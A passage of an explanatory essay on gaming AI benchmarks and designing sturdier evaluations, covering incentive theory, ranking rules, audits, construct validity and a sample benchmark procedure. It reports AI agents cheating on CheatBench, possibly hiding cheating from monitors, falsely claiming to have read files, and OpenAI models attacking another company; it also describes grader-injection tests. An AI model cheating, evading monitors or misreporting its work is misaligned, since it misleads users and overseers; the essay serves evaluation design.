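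Anthropic's results show that these scores can improve unevenly across tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 per cent on the nine CheatBench categories that count cheating attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 11 per cent. Between the two models, the rate fell from 100 per cent to zero in creative writing and from 95 per cent to zero in office work, but only from 87.5 to 62 per cent in mathematics. Claude Opus 5.5 may have improved generally but not on every kind of task, or it may have been trained on situations like some of those in the test. Thaman likewise found that models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

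A model that recognises a test could also behave well only while someone is watching. CheatBench shows no sign of this so far. Agents cheated in 74.6 per cent of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3 per cent of the others. But finding the bait gives an agent both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, which could hide a restraining effect of suspicion. The comparison also misses suspicions that agents did not express. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's designers, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors. A model that had learned this could get a low cheating score by hiding its cheating.

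## What evaluation designers can do

The evidence for Thomas and Uminsky's four remedies is uneven. Economic theory supports using several metrics, and recent studies show that qualitative review can change the meaning of a score. Outside audits have found faults, but hardly anyone has tested whether it helps to involve the people a test affects. All four remedies work better if the test measures the right thing, but many designers do not check whether it does.

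### Why one strong incentive backfires

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a team that builds a coding system can work on its benchmark score (effort a) or on its reliability in long projects (effort b), which nobody measures. The team enjoys its work up to a point and receives a bonus s for each unit of work on the score. It chooses a and b to maximise

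3(a + b) + s × a − (a² + b² + ab) / 2.

The last part is the cost of effort, and the term ab means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The solution is

a = 2 + 4s/3 and b = 2 − 2s/3.

If users need both qualities, the value of the system to them might be a × b.

| Bonus | Work on the score | Work on reliability | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
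| 2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A small bonus helps because the team works harder overall, but a large one draws so much effort away from reliability that the system becomes worthless, even as its score keeps rising. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task cannot be measured, weak incentives or even a fixed wage may work better than strong incentives. The English hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments to see new eye patients sooner fits the model well.

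In this model, a second metric can also help. If reliability were measurable and earned the same bonus, a bonus of 3 would lead to 4 units of work on each task and a value of 16. Strong incentives are then safe, provided that gaming the second metric is as hard as doing the honest work.

Thomas and Uminsky rely on a *Harvard Business Review* article for evidence that a slate of metrics reduces gaming. The article describes how the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, set performance metrics for three time horizons. These examples show what a slate looks like, but a firm's decision to adopt one is not evidence that gaming fell.

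Manheim adds in *Building less-flawed metrics* that even a crude measure of a neglected outcome can help. For example, if a school is rated only on reading and arithmetic, recording the hours spent on art would at least discourage the school from dropping it. But testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils can cheat on every test in the same way.

Using more metrics can reveal more. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, written by the head of a software company, describes a benchmark in which agents had to keep extending their own code as the requirements changed. The researchers measured how repetitive the code was and how much of its complexity was in functions that were already too complex. Repetition rose in 89.8 per cent of runs and the concentration of complexity rose in 80 per cent, whereas code in 20 human-maintained projects stayed fairly stable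 over time. Nobody was competing on these measures yet, so the study does not show whether they would remain valid if they became targets.

### Combining the results

Thomas advises against merging several metrics into one score, but a leaderboard with a single ranking has to merge them. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compared four ways of merging them. For each model on two benchmarks, they calculated how many tasks its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They assumed this training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median across all models.

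| Rule | What decides the ranking | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | Middle score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | Which of two models does better on most tasks | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | Average share of models matched or beaten per task | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is vulnerable because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on all the others. Suppose one model beats another on all ten tasks of a benchmark, and their averages are 75 and 70. The second model scores 45 on the hardest task, until its developer trains it on the answers and raises that score to 100. Its average rises to 75.5, and it takes first place. Under mean win rate, the other popular rule, a win by 50 points counts no more than a win by one, and the second model has overtaken its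 rival on only one task in ten.

The medians describe typical models, most of which start far behind the leader. A strong model needs to train on fewer tasks to reach first place, and the differences between the rules are less clear for such models. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put 0.33 per cent of models first under pairwise majority and 0.49 per cent under mean win rate, a difference well within the margin of error. Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard in general under mean win rate. This offers little protection against gaming in practice, since standard software solved both of their real cases exactly.

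Like the Arena's scores, though, mean win rate can change the order of two models when a third is added. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, began with mean win rate, but its 2025 version switched to the mean score partly for this reason.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace the difficulty to a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark uses only the order of the models on each task, and must cope with any possible set of orders. Arrow's theorem implies that it cannot meet all three of these conditions:

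1. No single task dictates the final ranking.
2. If every task puts model A above model B, so does the final ranking.
3. The order of A and B does not depend on which other models take part.

The theorem does not cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured how stable those are. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order, so it amounts to giving the task less weight. They searched for the combination of these changes that most altered the overall ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where models rank very differently across the six tasks, the changes could reverse the order of 54 per cent of model pairs. On GLUE, a collection of similar language tasks, they could reverse only 11 per cent.

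These are worst cases, in which nearly all of a task's answers could become random. But even when at least half of each task's answers were left unchanged, 13 per cent of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could swap ranks. Across seven benchmarks of this kind, those with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. The pattern was weaker across eleven benchmarks that use only the order of models.

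This supports Thomas's advice. A slate of metrics is useful because the metrics rank models differently, but the more their rankings differ, the more an overall ranking depends on arbitrary choices about weights. Designers can measure both the differences and this dependence in their own benchmark with *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from Hardt's department, Social Foundations of Computation. If rankings differ widely between tasks, publishing a score for each task is more informative than looking for a better formula to combine them.

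### Reading the work behind the score

An agent's transcript, the step-by-step record of what it did, can contradict its final answer. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text, and compared their reports with their transcripts. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent had not opened some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. So roughly half of all runs produced a misleading report, and these missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

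Expert review can similarly change the meaning of a score. The METR study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the automatic tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. The reviews also revealed changes between models that pass rates don't show. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found more basic errors in its work.

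This evidence is a good reason to include qualitative review, but review is expensive. Manheim also warns that people may try to please a human judge instead of doing better work, and that ratings can seem unfair. A sensible compromise is to score every answer automatically and have experts read a random sample, including some failures.

Designers need a field trial to learn what happens when people use a system at work, because transcripts and expert reviews don't show this. In a trial, the designer gives the system to some teams at random and compares their finished work with that of the other teams. Trials are too slow to rank every new model, but designers could run one occasionally to check whether higher scores still correspond to better work.

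### The people a test affects

The case for involving affected people rests mostly on plausible stories, such as Thomas's belief that teachers would have foreseen what test-based ratings would do. SWE-bench Verified is a partial example, because developers, who are among the likely users of coding systems, helped choose its tasks. Three developers judged each candidate task, and selecting the final 500 took 5,097 judgements, or about ten per selected task. If each judgement took 15 minutes, the review would have needed more than 1,200 hours of skilled work.

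The developers were reviewing existing tasks, though, not deciding what the benchmark should measure. When METR later consulted maintainers, many of their objections concerned code quality, which the tests did not measure. Asking maintainers at the start might have led to a measure of quality, and would have taken far less than 1,200 hours.

Manheim suggests that designers start by asking who will be affected, who will use the metric, and whose goals are relevant. Those goals may conflict. A school's metrics, for example, might have to serve employers, parents and pupils who want different things from education. Manheim argues that a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than none, so the designer should settle the conflict openly or measure the goals separately.

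### Outside auditors

Government bodies and independent organisations audited AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, looked for cheating in their own tests. The show notes for *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode about benchmark cheating, list an independent assessment by METR and Redwood of the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

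Some of the most detailed audits, such as the Cohere-led study of Chatbot Arena and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, came from companies whose own models compete on the benchmarks they audited. Such companies have the expertise and a strong motive to look for faults, but readers need enough data to check their conclusions, which OpenAI did not provide.

Access also limits what an auditor can find. Singh and colleagues could only estimate how many private variants each company had on the Arena, whereas an auditor with the Arena's own records could have counted them. An auditor who depends on fees from the company under review has a reason to be lenient. Funding from buyers or a public body would weaken that incentive.

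The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, notes that NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework endorses independent third-party audits. The framework is voluntary, however, so a company can decline an audit or decide what the auditor may see.

The industry case study *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* warns that Goodhart's law also applies to the metrics auditors use. It mentions a list of more than 20 fairness metrics. If a company could choose among them after seeing the results, it could report the most flattering one.

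Even so, audits have a better record than consultation. They exposed broken tasks in two leading coding benchmarks, and the Arena tightened several rules after Singh and colleagues criticised it. But these are audits someone chose to carry out and publish, so they do not show how often audits miss serious problems.

### Checking what a test measures

None of these remedies can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that designers seldom establish construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept those that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

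Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Many designers also weakened their benchmarks by taking questions from whatever material was easy to get. AIME, for example, is a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME may therefore overstate how well it handles larger numbers.

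These percentages are approximate because agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most influential ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

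| Recommendation | Their assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Clear, but should assess reading comprehension and reasoning separately |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips can lower scores, so the grader could accept an unevaluated expression |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied and checked by people, but should include reworded questions |
| State the limits of reused data | Not a problem, because the questions were new |
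| Prepare for contamination | Needs unpublished questions and a canary string |
| Compare models statistically | Good, with a large sample and repeated runs |
| Analyse the errors | Missing, though later researchers did it |
| Justify the test's validity | Should explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find a test in their training data and remove it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally a valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly one of "logical reasoning". Their review shows what designers leave out, but does not address whether designers who follow the checklist produce better tests.

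Designers can check more directly what a benchmark measures when they have results from many models on many tests. Tests should rank models more similarly when they measure the same quality than when they measure different ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Tests of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities often agreed as closely with tests of a different capability as with tests of the same one. In some cases, the format of a test affected this agreement more than its subject did.

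To find tests with misleading names, Desai and colleagues calculated

mismatch = average correlation with tests of another quality − average correlation with tests of its own,

ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. If a bias test had an average correlation of 0.4 with other bias tests and 0.7 with reasoning tests, its mismatch would be 0.3, which suggests that it mainly measures reasoning. They found a mismatch of this kind for accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

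Weak agreement between two safety tests does not prove that either is bad, because they may cover different parts of a broad concept. Strong agreement is also ambiguous, since developers who improve a model's reasoning often improve its knowledge at the same time. The findings still matter when choosing a slate of benchmarks, because five capability benchmarks with almost identical rankings provide little more information than one, and a single bias benchmark may provide almost no information about bias.

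### Making a metric harder to game

*Building less-flawed metrics* offers the fullest design advice. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people will exploit a metric before introducing it. For AI agents, this includes attacking the grader and checking that an empty answer scores zero. But fixes for gaming should not dictate how people work. If a school measured classroom hours and then added separate requirements for lesson planning and meetings with colleagues, teachers could no longer decide how to use their time.

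Randomness can reduce what developers gain from gaming a benchmark. Suppose a designer prepares three sets of tasks and announces that only one will count, to be drawn at random after all entries are in. A developer who prepares for one set and raises their score on it by 12 points gains 4 points on average. Manheim notes that people may find this unfair, and that randomly chosen weights reflect the designer's goals less well than deliberately chosen ones.

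Another option is to set a pass mark and give no extra reward for scores above it. In the coding team example, this would be like ending the bonus before it drew too much effort away from reliability. But limits can become targets too. Manheim cites a remark that airlines schedule crews close to the legal maximum of working hours, much as English hospitals discharged or admitted many patients just before the four-hour limit.

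Secret metrics work best if designers use them once and then replace them, because people gradually work out what the metrics measure. Designers can also choose some details after the results are in, but they should announce the possible choices beforehand, for example by reserving the right to drop one of five tests if someone has clearly gamed it. Otherwise they could pick whichever details favour their preferred winner.

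Manheim also recommends setting a date to review each metric. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* goes further, calling for oversight systems that detect when their own instruments are getting worse and reform themselves. Both proposals are reasonable, but they rest on argument and past failures, not on trials comparing designs.

### Audit trails and private tests

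Outsiders can judge a score only if they know how the test was made and checked. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found no standard guidelines for evaluating and comparing models on leaderboards. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record should include a separate score for that part.

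Scoring the clean tasks separately can reveal contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, 50 of which may have leaked, and a model scores 70 per cent overall but 62 per cent on the 150 clean tasks. It has therefore solved 93 clean tasks and 47 of the 50 suspect ones, or 94 per cent. Unless the suspect tasks are much easier, the model has probably seen some of the answers.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. In the essay, Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal coding test, an Anthropic test of agents, and a test by the coding company Cursor, and objects that outsiders can't check the results. The Decoder reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was building more private tests after giving up on SWE-bench Verified.

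Keeping questions private makes it harder to train on them, but it also hides the designer's mistakes. OpenAI could find broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because Scale AI had published them, and a fully private version might have gone on rejecting correct answers for years. Private questions can also leak. A developer that runs its own model for the test receives the questions, and repeated scores reveal information about the test unless the organiser uses a method such as the Ladder.

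The credibility of a private test depends largely on who runs it. A company that writes the test, runs its own model on it and advertises the score controls every step. An independent organisation has less reason to favour one model, and it can show all the questions to an auditor without publishing them. It can also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so that outsiders can check the earlier scores. This arrangement keeps most of the protection against leaks, but it costs more because someone has to keep writing new questions.

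### A procedure for one benchmark

Suppose a charity runs advice centres for tenants in England and wants to know which AI systems can draft replies to letters about housing problems. It could build a benchmark as follows.

1. Write down the claim the score should support. Here it is that a housing adviser could send the draft after only minor edits. The claim covers letters in English and excludes court cases.

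2. Ask the people affected what could go wrong. The charity pays 12 tenants and eight advisers for two hours each, or 40 hours in all. The tenants worry most about missing a deadline to challenge an eviction, and the advisers about drafts that cite Scottish law. Both problems become separate measures.

3. Draw tasks from real work. With permission, the charity takes a random sample of 400 recent letters, balanced by type of problem, and removes personal details. It publishes 100 and keeps 300 private.

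4. Decide how the results will count before seeing any. The charity reports legal accuracy, deadlines and clarity separately, and sets a pass mark of 95 per cent for deadlines. A wrong deadline costs more than an admission of uncertainty, so guessing doesn't pay.

5. Try to cheat. Staff submit blank replies, one standard letter for every tenant, and text that instructs the grader to award full marks. They fix the grader until all of these fail.

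6. Compare the grader with people. Two advisers read 60 drafts without knowing which system wrote them. If the grader has approved 12 drafts that the advisers would not send, and most of these leave out the notice period, the charity adds a check for it and repeats the comparison with new drafts.

7. Work out which differences are meaningful. A system that gets 80 per cent of the 300 private letters right has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors of two systems are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.3, so the charity treats a lead of less than 6.5 points as a tie.

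8. Hire an outside auditor. A university law clinic gets access to all 400 letters, the grader's code and every result. The charity pays a fee agreed in advance, accepts no money from AI companies, and lets the clinic publish whatever it finds.

9. Publish the scores with their audit trail. This includes the letters removed during checking, the auditor's findings and the results of every version a company entered, with a limit of two versions at a time.

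10. Replace 100 of the private letters every six months and publish the old ones. If systems average 84 per cent on the old letters but 72 on the new ones, and advisers find both sets equally hard, the old letters have probably leaked and the charity discards the scores based on them. It also repeats the blind review each time. If the advisers no longer prefer drafts from the higher-scoring systems, the charity stops publishing the ranking until it has found out why.
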